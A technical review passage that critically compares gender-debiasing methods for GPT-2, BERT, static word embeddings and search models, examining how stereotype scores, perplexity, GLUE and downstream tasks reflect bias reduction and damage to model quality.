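Meade and colleagues measured bias with three intrinsic tests. One of them, StereoSet, gives three ways to complete a sentence. "Our housekeeper is", for example, can end with "Mexican" (the stereotype), "American" (the anti-stereotype) or "computer" (nonsense). The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The language-modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the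 model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful ending than to the nonsense one.

CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence about mansions. Its stereotype score works the same way. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts the WEAT's words into simple sentences and compares the vectors of those sentences.

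### What the methods did to GPT-2 and BERT

The table gives results for gender debiasing. Perplexity is measured on a tenth of Wikitext-2, and the stereotype scores come from StereoSet. BERT doesn't predict words in order, so it has no ordinary perplexity. Its figure is a pseudo-perplexity, for which each word is hidden in turn and BERT predicts it from all the others. This is an easier task, so the two models' figures are not comparable. The GLUE score is an average over nine language-understanding tasks, and higher is better.

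| Method | GPT-2: perplexity | GPT-2: stereotype score | GPT-2: GLUE | BERT: pseudo-perplexity | BERT: stereotype score | BERT: GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.16 | 62.65 | 73.01 | 4.47 | 60.28 | 77.74 |
| Self-Debias | 31.91 | 60.84 | not applicable | 5.49 | 59.34 | not applicable |
| CDA | 35.34 | 64.02 | 74.21 | 4.10 | 59.61 | 77.52 |
| Dropout | 37.37 | 63.35 | 73.16 | 4.20 | 60.66 | 76.28 |
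| INLP | 42.53 | 60.17 | 73.06 | 6.15 | 57.25 | 76.76 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.49 | 56.05 | 72.63 | 4.48 | 59.37 | 77.81 |

Every method increased GPT-2's loss, by between 0.06 nats per token (Self-Debias) and 0.78 (SentenceDebias). Even the largest increase was less than a third of the 2.6-nat increase in Lu and colleagues' network.

In BERT, by contrast, CDA lowered pseudo-perplexity by 8% and dropout lowered it by 6%. Meade and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the extra training on Wikipedia, also the source of the test text. If so, we can learn little about debiasing from the improvement, and a fair comparison would need a BERT with the same extra training and no swapped words. Meade and colleagues do not explain why similar training made GPT-2 worse. CDA raised its perplexity by 17%, whereas Lu and colleagues, who used CDA from the start of training, saw an increase of less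 than 1%.

SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity but barely changed BERT's. INLP raised both models' perplexity by about the same proportion, but it ran for eight times as many rounds on BERT. Each round can remove up to three directions because the classifier has three classes, so INLP may have removed as many as 240 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, but at most 30 in GPT-2's. Both results suggest that GPT-2 is much more sensitive to edits of its last hidden state. This may be because the edits directly change GPT-2's word scores, while BERT has another trained layer in between. BERT can also use the words after the masked word, which may make up for some of the lost information.

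Meade and colleagues call Self-Debias the strongest method because it lowered the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores of both BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion. They also say it had "minimal impact" on language modelling, which is fair for GPT-2, but BERT's pseudo-perplexity rose by 23%.

It is also unclear why Self-Debias worked on GPT-2 at all. The method relies on the model's ability to recognise undesirable text, and Schick and colleagues found that this ability depends on model size. When they tested whether models could identify text containing things like threats or profanity, the largest GPT-2 was right 72.7% of the time, while the small version did no better than chance. The small model may be better at recognising stereotypes, which is a different task.

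### Why the GLUE scores barely moved

GPT-2's average GLUE score changed by at most 1.2 points, and BERT's by at most 1.5. Even after SentenceDebias had more than doubled its perplexity, GPT-2 lost only 0.38 points. (Self-Debias has no GLUE score because it works only when a model assigns probabilities to words.)

Meade and colleagues offer two explanations. The edits may not have damaged the representations enough to matter for these tasks. Each model also receives further training on each task before the test, so it can relearn whatever it needs. The second explanation fits the results from recurrent networks, where edits did little harm if the other layers could adapt to them.

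Some of the small changes in the averages come mostly or entirely from a single task. Nearly four-fifths of GPT-2's gain from CDA comes from CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. GPT-2's score on it rose from 29.1 to 37.6. BERT's loss under INLP comes entirely from WNLI, a pronoun task. If WNLI is excluded, INLP raises BERT's average from 82.0 to 82.2.

*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) reports a similar outcome for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after debiasing by further training. Its average GLUE score was 0.79 before debiasing and 0.79 or 0.80 afterward, depending on the target distribution. However, critics doubt that GLUE is a good measure of what models lose through debiasing.

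ALBERT is the main exception. Dropout reduced its GLUE average from 79.1 to 73.4 and its CoLA score from 55.5 to 12.4. CDA and dropout each cut its StereoSet language-modelling score from about 90 to 77, and repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results. So retraining methods can also seriously damage a model, even though they let every layer adapt.

### How a worse model can look less biased

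A model that picks between "Mexican" and "American" at random will get a perfect stereotype score of 50 on average, without modeling language at all. Meade and colleagues conclude that a debiased model may get a better score "by just becoming a worse language model".

Their results for GPT-2 fit this worry. Among the four methods that change the model's weights or hidden states, the more a method raised perplexity, the lower its stereotype score was. CDA had the highest stereotype score, followed by dropout, INLP and SentenceDebias. Four methods are too few to prove anything, and the pattern could also arise because a stronger edit removes more bias and does more damage. We can't tell from the stereotype score which explanation is right.

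In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to rewrite some of a model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences would become equally probable. Their training objective also included a term to protect the model's language ability. When they left this term out, GPT-2 Medium's stereotype score for gender was 52.55, close to the ideal of 50, but its language-modelling score fell from 93 to 41. Random choice would give a language-modelling score of 50, so more often than not the model rated nonsense such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys" as more probable than a meaningful sentence.

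StereoSet's creators tried to deal with the problem by combining the two scores. If $lms$ is the language-modelling score and $ss$ the stereotype score, the combined score is

$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}$$

An ideal model scores 100, a model that always prefers the stereotype scores 0, and a model that chooses at random scores 50. The broken GPT-2 drops from 64 to 39, so the score does reflect a complete collapse.

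The formula is much less good at detecting moderate damage. Applying it to the GPT-2 results of Meade and colleagues gives 68.0 for the original model, 69.8 for Self-Debias, 73.0 for INLP and 76.9 for SentenceDebias. SentenceDebias scores highest even though it more than doubled perplexity. This happens because the language-modelling test is so easy that the model only has to assign a higher probability to "American" than to "computer". SentenceDebias lost 3.6 points on this test, and INLP gained 0.6 points even though its perplexity rose by 41%. These cases show that perplexity and the language-modelling score can't substitute for each other, despite the strong correlation that Meade and colleagues describe.

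Researchers still use the combined score. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it and the language-modelling score to argue that an improved form of CDA preserves language ability.

The bias benchmarks have other weaknesses. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so each one moves the score by almost a full point. The unedited GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT, yet the average effect size rose from 0.11 to 0.48 after CDA. A score of 50 does not establish that a model is unbiased, since strong biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

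### Editing only the occupation words

In *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance* (2022), Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that it does not. They edit the embeddings of occupation words in GPT-2 and freeze everything else.

For each occupation, GPT-2 itself writes 500 sentence openings, such as "The nurse said that", using no gendered words. It keeps adding words until "he" and "she" are both reasonably likely to come next, or until the opening reaches about 15 words. The method then computes the share $p_i$ of the probability that goes to "he" rather than "she" after opening $i$, and adjusts the occupation's vector $x$ to a new value $\hat x$ that minimises

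$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1 + p_i\log_2 p_i + (1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i)\bigr] + \alpha\,\|\hat x - x\|^2$$

The bracket is 0 when the two pronouns are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of one. The last term keeps the new vector close to the old one, and Liu and colleagues weighted it heavily, at 1,000. Unlike hard debiasing, this method does not need a gender direction, because it works backward from the model's predictions.

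They support it with a causal argument. Let $X$ be the embedding, $K$ the model's other weights and $Y$ the gender it predicts, and let $x_0$ and $k_0$ be the unbiased values that $X$ and $K$ ought to have. The total bias then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y\mid x,k]-E[Y\mid x_0,k_0]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[Y\mid x,k]-E[Y\mid x_0,k]}_{\text{from the embedding}} + \underbrace{E[Y\mid x_0,k]-E[Y\mid x_0,k_0]}_{\text{from the other weights}}$$

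According to Liu and colleagues, earlier methods harmed language models because they changed $K$, which also holds the model's general abilities. Correcting only $X$ removes the first part of the bias and leaves $K$ unchanged, so the model should keep its performance.

The last step does not follow. The equation splits bias into parts and has no term for model quality. Predictions depend on $X$ and $K$ together, and training fitted $K$ to the old $X$. Lu and colleagues also left $K$ unchanged when they edited their recurrent network, and the edit still ruined it. Nor can changes to $K$ explain all the earlier damage, since SentenceDebias and INLP, as Meade and colleagues used them, don't alter any weights.

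If the method does little harm to the model, the more likely reasons are that it edits few words and doesn't move their vectors far. But its effects spread beyond occupations. GPT-2 splits "jeweler" and "entertainer" into two tokens each, with the same second token. Liu and colleagues give such a token the average of its edited vectors, which changes every other word that contains it. Because GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, the edit also affects how likely the model is to produce that token.

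| GPT-2 version | Parameters | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 25.2 | 26.3 | 55.77 | 49.02 |
| Medium | 345 million | 18.5 | 36.9 | 53.66 | 46.34 |
| Large | 774 million | 16.4 | 16.5 | 52.08 | 50.00 |

The losses for the small and large models are slight, at 4% and less than 1%. But the medium model's perplexity doubled, even though its other weights were also frozen. That is a loss of 0.69 nats per token, whereas going from the small model to the large one, with more than six times as many parameters, gains only 0.43 nats. Debiasing also didn't reduce the medium model's measured bias, since its stereotype score ended up exactly as far below 50 as it had been above it. This result contradicts the theory, and Liu and colleagues do not explain it.

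The evidence that the method reduces bias is also thin. They used only the StereoSet examples that involve both gender and occupation, and their percentages fit a test of 57 items. If that is right, the large model's improvement from 52.08 to 50.00 comes from a single sentence (24 out of 48 instead of 25). On SEAT, they report that their method did best on the small model, with effect sizes of 0.1377 and 0.0029 on two tests. But Meade and colleagues measured 0.138 and 0.003 for the same model without debiasing. The method probably had no effect on these tests because they compare names and gendered words with words for career and family, not with occupations.

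### The impossible baselines

Liu and colleagues compare their method with three others and report very large differences in perplexity. In their tests, GPT-2 small had a perplexity of about $6.7\times10^{16}$ after INLP, $2.7\times10^{11}$ after SentenceDebias, and $1.1\times10^{46}$ after further training with Qian and colleagues' gender-equalising loss. Meade and colleagues found 42.5 for INLP and 65.5 for SentenceDebias on the same model.

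The loss of gender information can't alone explain these numbers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each one the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. A perplexity of $10^{16}$ means that the model almost always gives nearly all the probability to wrong tokens. The problem also didn't occur in the large model, where INLP gave a perplexity of 21.1, SentenceDebias 16.5 and the gender-equalising loss 17.1.

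The two teams used different code, and their unedited models had perplexities of 25.2 and 30.2, so they probably used different test text or settings. That could account for a difference of a few points, but not for fifteen orders of magnitude. Too many rounds of INLP might explain one of the figures, since Meade and colleagues had to stop at ten, but not the other two. The most likely cause seems to be a fault in the code or in the settings for the smaller models, but the published details aren't enough to confirm this.

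For GPT-2 small, the GLUE scores that Liu and colleagues list for INLP and SentenceDebias exactly match those in the earlier survey by Meade and colleagues on all nine tasks, and were almost certainly taken from it. If so, the GLUE scores and the perplexities describe different models under the same name, and the extremely high perplexities should not count as evidence against INLP or SentenceDebias. Self-Debias is a more useful comparison. It raised the small model's perplexity by 6% in the earlier survey, while the occupation edit raised it by 4%.

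### Newer models

Xu and colleagues came closest to repeating the survey on newer models. They ran the survey's code on Gemma-2b, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The table shows gender stereotype scores on StereoSet, with the change in the language-modelling score in brackets.

| Model | No debiasing | SentenceDebias | INLP | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
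| GPT-2 medium | 65.58 | 67.99 (+0.29) | 63.17 (−5.15) | 60.28 (−3.47) |
| Gemma-2b | 69.25 | 68.86 (−2.65) | 52.17 (−12.50) | 65.70 (−35.93) |
| Mistral-7B | 70.19 | 68.36 (−0.61) | 69.22 (+0.35) | 61.79 (−39.28) |
| Llama3-8B | 72.25 | 68.55 (−0.22) | 68.17 (−1.43) | 65.46 (−40.04) |

On the two largest models, SentenceDebias and INLP did not reduce bias much, but they also did little harm to language modelling. The one large reduction in bias, from INLP on Gemma-2b, came with a 12.5-point drop in the language-modelling score, so here again the model may look fairer only because it has become worse.

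Self-Debias, the method that harmed GPT-2 least in the earlier survey, brought all three newer models close to chance. On Llama3-8B, the loss was 40 points for gender but only 2.5 for race, although the introductions for the two differ by about a word. It is unclear whether the method is extremely sensitive to wording in these models or something went wrong in adapting the code.

Xu and colleagues' method lowered Llama3-8B's stereotype score to 49.18, but it also lowered the model's language-modelling score by 13.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of "little to no impact". They also found that changing the lowest layers did more harm than changing the highest ones, probably because every later layer builds on the altered values, just as all the layers build on the input embedding.

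Many later papers reuse old scores instead of running the methods again, which can introduce errors. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists StereoSet gender scores of 65.58 for GPT-2 and 64.02 for GPT-2 with CDA, but these appear to come from models of different sizes. The first matches Xu and colleagues' score for the medium model, and the second matches Meade and colleagues' score for the small model with CDA. The comparison makes CDA seem to help, although in Meade and colleagues' results CDA raised the small model's score from 62.65 to 64.02.

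Perplexity is reported less often than StereoSet scores for newer models, but Shan and Mueller (2025) measured it for Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into many separate features, and zeroed the features most closely linked to a demographic task while the model ran. Removing features tied to race and names cut bias by 34.2% and raised perplexity by 3.4%, while removing those tied to gender and professions cut bias by only 6.1% and raised perplexity by 70.5%.

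## Do applications suffer, and for whom?

Debiasing usually harms applications much less than language modelling, as GPT-2's nearly unchanged GLUE scores in the survey by Meade and colleagues suggest. But a small average loss can hide larger losses for some people. After debiasing, BERT's performance fell more on sentences with female words than on GLUE as a whole. In a job-classification task, an edit that narrowed the gap between men and women made the classifier slightly worse for both.

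### What the GLUE averages leave out

Removing gender from a model should mainly affect how it handles sentences about women, men and stereotyped jobs. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) counted such sentences in GLUE's development data. Of nearly 60,000 items, about 24% contained a female word such as "she", and 11% contained an occupation.

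They then debiased BERT with CDA, dropout or context debiasing while training it for each task. Meade and colleagues had also tested the first two. Context debiasing is the closest of the three to embedding debiasing, because it trains the model to keep its hidden states for occupation words at right angles to vectors that represent gender. The table shows how CDA changed the scores on five of the tasks.

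| Task | All items | Items with female words | Items with occupations | Change: all | Change: female words | Change: occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,043 | 174 | 96 | −1.36 | −3.42 | −1.45 |
| QQP (matching questions) | 40,430 | 7,415 | 3,331 | −0.21 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 872 | 187 | 75 | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 1,500 | 513 | 151 | −1.01 | −1.95 | −1.10 |
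| WNLI (pronouns) | 71 | 27 | 6 | −2.82 | −3.07 | −2.71 |

In all 27 combinations of task and method, BERT did worse on the items with female words than on the full set. Looking only at the average would sometimes miss the harm to these items. Dropout, for example, raised the overall CoLA score by 0.42 points but lowered it by 0.14 on sentences with female words.

CDA lowered scores the most, by an average of 1.0 point across the nine tasks and 1.6 points on items with female words, compared with about 0.3 and 0.6 for each of the other methods. Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to CDA swapping words without regard to context, which turns "she gets pregnant" into "he gets pregnant" and destroys useful knowledge. In the coreference systems of Lu and colleagues, CDA had seemed to cause almost no loss in performance.

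A further experiment varied the share of training examples with swapped pronouns from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 points, on the three largest tasks. As the share rose, a separate test showed less bias, and the losses on items with female, male or occupation words grew. On two of the three tasks, the overall score rose and fell without a clear trend, so it was a poor indicator of how strongly the method had affected the model.

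This evidence has serious limits. Kaneko and colleagues used a single version of BERT, gave no error bars and did not mention repeating the training with other random seeds. Most of the effects are around a point or less, and the striking CoLA figure is based on only 174 sentences, so a few changed answers could explain it. The WNLI figures are also odd. With six occupation items, one changed answer moves accuracy by 16.7 points. The reported changes for the three methods lie between 1.61 and 2.71, which would require averaging over more than forty runs.

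The word counts also look doubtful. Male words supposedly occur in 98% of QNLI items and in every WNLI item. The search probably matched parts of words, finding "he" inside "the". If so, it also found "her" inside "there" and "other". The true share of items about women would then be below 24%, which would strengthen the complaint about GLUE, but the group with female words would be a poor sample of sentences about women. The agreement across 27 comparisons still suggests a real pattern, although the comparisons aren't independent, because the three methods share the same test items and the same unedited model.

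### Who loses when a classifier reads biographies

*Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) uses a task closer to a real use. A classifier predicts a person's profession from a short online biography, as an employer might do to decide who should see a job advertisement. The biographies come from a dataset called Bias in Bios, where each is labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders.

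For each profession $p$, they calculated the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of its members whom the classifier recognises, separately for women and men. They combined the differences into a single gap:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{p}\left(\text{TPR}_{\text{women},p} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},p}\right)^2}$$

Of the four methods they compared, only INLP edits the model's representations, here BERT's. Besides CDA, they tested "equality of opportunity", which adjusts the classifier to make the two genders' rates equal, and decoupling, which trains a separate classifier for each gender. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

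| Method | Accuracy | TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89 | 80.58 | 78.70 | 15.65 |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.81 | 73.35 | 71.41 | 11.98 |
| Decoupling | 79.87 | 80.57 | 78.67 | 15.61 |
| CDA | 79.79 | 80.56 | 78.51 | 14.15 |
| INLP | 78.14 | 78.90 | 76.77 | 12.11 |

Every method lowered the true positive rate for both women and men, but the losses from decoupling and CDA are too small to matter. INLP reduced the gap by 3.5 points and accuracy by 1.75 points. CDA reduced the gap by 1.5 points and accuracy by 0.10, so INLP lost about seven times as much accuracy for each point of gap removed. Kaneko and colleagues found the opposite order, with CDA doing more harm than the method that acts on hidden states. A swapped pronoun probably does less damage in a biography, where the profession usually stays plausible, than in a test of grammar or logic.

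Zhu and colleagues propose a no-harm constraint on debiasing, under which the protected group must do no worse than before and the gap between the groups must shrink substantially. A stricter version also rules out losses for the other group. They define the protected group as whichever gender the classifier served worse before debiasing. Across all professions combined, that group is men, so the headline finding of harm to the protected group does not mean that women in particular did worse.

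No method met the constraint in more than half of the professions. INLP met it in 12 of the 28, if any reduction in the gap counts. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because a method with no real effect would also tend to fail in most professions. It would pass only where chance both raised the worse-served group's rate and narrowed the gap. Decoupling did best overall while changing almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the constraint as a test that a method should pass before anyone considers its other merits.

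Results for single professions show that two methods can narrow the same gender gap in different ways. The original classifier recognised 62.4% of male surgeons and 36.1% of female ones. Equality of opportunity lowered the men's rate to 40.2% and left the women's at 36.9%, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the classifier recognised fewer men. INLP raised the women's rate to 42.6% and lowered the men's to 58.3%. It also raised the rate for male interior designers by 10 points and lowered it for female ones by 7, as one would expect if the classifier had been using gender as a clue to the profession. But the rate fell for both genders among nurses and pastors, including a drop from 55.8% to 51.2% for female pastors.

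These single-profession figures for INLP are unstable. The rate for female surgeons had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the five runs, more than the 6.5-point gain, so whether they end up better off seems to depend on the run. INLP did reliably narrow the gap between male and female surgeons, which varied by only about half a point.

### Did debiasing improve machine translation?

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, reported that translation improved. They trained English-to-Spanish transformers on 16.6 million sentence pairs and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. A system that learned its own vectors scored 29.78. The other systems started from ready-made vectors in the encoder (which processes the English), the decoder (which produces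 the Spanish) or both, and adjusted them during training. GN-GloVe is a version of GloVe that confines gender to particular dimensions during training.

| Starting vectors | Encoder | Decoder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.21 | 30.24 | 30.62 |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 30.16 | 30.09 | 29.95 |
| GN-GloVe | 29.12 | 30.13 | 30.74 |

The claimed gain of up to one point is the difference between 30.74 and 29.78. Most of it comes from using pre-trained vectors, since ordinary GloVe already reaches 30.62. The fair comparison is with ordinary GloVe in the same position. Against that baseline, hard debiasing lowered the score all three times, by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.67 points. GN-GloVe lowered it twice, by 1.09 and 0.11 points, and raised it once, by 0.12.

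Escudé Font and Costa-jussà give one score per system, with no repeated runs and no significance test, so a gain of 0.12 is no evidence of improvement. Their gender results suggest that the systems varied a great deal for reasons unrelated to debiasing. The systems should translate "friend" as the feminine "amiga" in sentences such as "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk". With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system did so 2.6% of the time when the vectors were in the encoder and 100% when they were in both the encoder and the decoder. With hard-debiased vectors, it did so 100% of the time when they were in the encoder and 12% when they were in the decoder. The system without ready-made vectors did so 99.8% of the time. The experiment does support the conclusion that debiasing vectors before training did little harm to translation, which agrees with the coreference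 results of Lu and colleagues.

Editing a finished translation system is riskier. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) describes tests on OPUS-MT, a transformer that translates from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. Editing the vectors of every token garbled the output. Editing only the names of professions that the system stores as single tokens worked better. On 1,584 sentences that go against stereotype, such as those about a female doctor, the share translated with the correct gender rose from 57.7% to 61.9% in German and from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian, where fewer professions are single tokens.

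Hard debiasing lowered BLEU slightly, as did LEACE, a newer technique that removes every linear trace of an attribute while changing the vectors as little as possible. INLP improved gender accuracy but lowered BLEU more. Hard debiasing changed 184 of the 1,584 Hebrew translations, and a human check found that it corrected the profession's gender in about 59 of them and made it wrong in about 6.

### Search engines and other modern embedding models

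Most current uses of embeddings involve vectors for whole passages. A search system, for example, turns a query and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Because the system compares edited vectors only with each other, no part of it was trained to use the original ones. A careful edit should therefore harm it less than it harms a language model.

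The results in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) fit that expectation, although the edits removed information about a document's language or source, not gender. The researchers applied LEACE to ten embedding models. In one test, a model had to match German and French summaries of the same Swiss court case. The model had been grouping documents by language, so it ranked the right summary first 18% of the time before the edit, compared with 75% after it. To check for side effects, the researchers used two of the models to test edits fitted to one collection on unrelated legal and news searches. No search score fell by more than 0.01, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1.

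They also report that deleting just the direction of greatest variation cut one legal search score from 0.656 to 0.018. It is hard to believe that losing one dimension in 384 would do this much damage. With the same model, deleting that direction barely changed the score on a search for matching court summaries (0.487 before, 0.478 after), so the large drop may come from a fault in the test.

Some gender edits to search models have done more damage. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using a retrieved document. Asked for a famous athlete or writer, six language models and the search model all favoured men. To offset this bias, the team tried to make the search model favour women, either by training it further or by stretching each query's vector along the direction of the word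 "female". The search model originally scored 0.526 on a standard set of searches. It scored between 0.519 and 0.528 after further training, but only between 0.380 and 0.419 with stretched vectors, a loss of at least 20%.

The stretched vectors did badly partly because the edit applied to every query, including medical and financial ones that have nothing to do with gender. The edit also amplified a gender component, so the result is weak evidence of how much removing one would reduce quality. It does show that retraining a model can shift its bias with almost no loss of quality where a crude edit to its vectors causes a large loss.

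Leaving the vectors unedited also harms people. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) reports that every unedited model in its tests ranked job titles differently for feminine and masculine forms of the same query. The differences were generally largest in German.

### When perplexity is a useful warning

Perplexity should be a good guide to damage in applications that use a model's word probabilities directly, such as writing or translating text. The garbled output from OPUS-MT is consistent with this, since translation systems also choose each word by its score. Perplexity is a poor guide when engineers train the model further for a task, because that training can compensate for the damage, as it apparently did for GPT-2 on GLUE. Search models don't predict words, so they have no perplexity. The studies of translation, biographies and search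 did not report perplexity, so these distinctions are based on how the systems work and on the survey by Meade and colleagues.

Perplexity is an average, so even for a system that writes text, it can obscure a concentrated decline in quality, as the GLUE score can. Suppose an edit adds 0.5 nats to the loss on the 2% of words that depend on someone's gender and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability the model gives the correct word in those places would fall by about 40%, while its perplexity would rise by only 1%.

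## Does editing embeddings reduce bias where it matters?

Editing embeddings sometimes reduces bias in practical tasks, but much less reliably than scores on bias tests suggest. After hard debiasing, a classifier could still identify the original gender association of 89% of strongly stereotyped words. In one job-classification experiment, the standard edit widened the gap between women and men, while a more thorough edit narrowed it by a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. An edited model can also relearn the same bias from new data when engineers train it further.

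### What remains in the vectors

Hard debiasing removes every neutral word's component along the gender direction, so it succeeds completely by the direct bias measure. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether stereotypes remained in a form that this measure misses. From the original Google News vectors, they took the 500 words that leaned most towards "she" and the 500 that leaned most towards "he", excluding words on the method's lists of gendered terms, such as "mother". They then used a standard clustering algorithm to split the debiased vectors of these words into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

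They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. In a third test, they counted the stereotypically male words among each profession's nearest neighbours and correlated that number with the profession's original bias. They ran all three tests on GN-GloVe as well.

| Test | Google News: original | Google News: hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
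| Clusters match original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Professions: correlation of bias with male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The edit leaves so much bias behind because it barely changes how close neutral words are to one another, as the word-similarity benchmarks showed. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that these remaining links are the dangerous ones. Even without the word "she", a program trained on biased hiring decisions can learn to mark down a whole group of words that tend to appear in women's CVs.

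The clustering result probably overstates the problem, however. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning ones included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm would separate motherhood and clothing from sport even if the vectors held no stereotypes, and an edit that merged these topics would destroy the words' meanings. The figures for professions are better evidence, since debiasing is meant to fix these words. Hard debiasing had some effect on them, reducing the share of variation in male neighbours explained by original bias from 56% to 37%.

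Removing one direction may not be enough. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed progressively more directions from GloVe, word2vec and fastText (which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling). They found the directions by principal component analysis of gendered pairs, much as hard debiasing does. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%.

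Removing the first component reduced direct bias to nearly zero in all three embeddings. WEAT scores fell more slowly and rose again at some steps. When Kresin and colleagues removed one component at a time, no single component had much effect on the WEAT. Deleting more components left words with fewer of their original nearest neighbours.

Some of these results were bound to happen. Deleting the gender direction, or one very close to it, has to bring direct bias near zero. Kresin and colleagues also report that the vectors moved further from their original positions with every removal, but they could not have done otherwise. If $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the deleted components, which are all at right angles to one another, a vector $v$ moves by

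$$\|v-v'\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v\cdot u_i)^2}$$

and adding terms to this sum can't make it smaller. The results for the WEAT and for neighbours are more informative because neither follows from the algebra. They suggest that someone who keeps deleting components will go on losing word meanings without any assurance of losing more bias.

Gender information is also spread across dimensions in transformers. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can separate male from female in BERT's hidden states, and that each of five dimensions separates them fairly well on its own.

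### Do better scores mean fairer applications?

Leftover information does harm only if an application uses it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and made less biased and more biased versions in two ways. The first was to remove some sentences from the training text, either stereotyped ones ("She was a talented housekeeper") to reduce bias or counter-stereotyped ones to increase it. The second was to adjust the trained vectors with Attract-Repel, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to reduce bias, or the reverse to increase it.

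For each set of vectors, the researchers kept the vectors fixed and trained a system to resolve coreference in English or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish. They then compared the system's precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) between groups. If the WEAT is a good guide, vectors with higher WEAT scores should produce larger gaps.

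Across hundreds of trained models, bias in the embeddings did not consistently correlate with bias in the applications. The clearest correlation, for coreference with word2vec, was positive and moderate, but there was none for coreference with fastText. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive when the team had moved the vectors and negative when it had changed the training text. The choice of embedding program could also reverse the direction of an application's bias. Before any changes, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, and 4 points lower with word2vec.

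Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected hard debiasing to improve WEAT scores without affecting applications, because Gonen and Goldberg had found that it leaves clusters of neighbours in place. The prediction was reasonable, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test hard debiasing.

The choice of words in the WEAT lists may also explain part of the missing correlation. Those lists compared things like mathematics and the arts, whereas WinoBias, the bias test for coreference, tests occupations. It has sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", along with versions that go against the stereotype. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with words taken from the application tests. The correlation for WinoBias rose from between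 −0.22 and 0.11 to between 0.83 and 0.91, but for gender bias in hate speech it stayed between −0.14 and 0.33.

An intrinsic bias test can predict an application's behaviour if it measures the same stereotype and the application depends on a few particular words. Katô and Miyao's experiment was a favourable case because they edited the occupations that WinoBias tests, along with their near neighbours. Even so, the system was still unfair when the WEAT score was zero, with F1 about 0.1 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for stereotyped sentences than for the others.

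Results for transformers also depend on the choice of test. One intrinsic measure correlated strongly with application bias when it was computed on the application's own dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) applied it to WinoBias instead.

### A more thorough edit that worked

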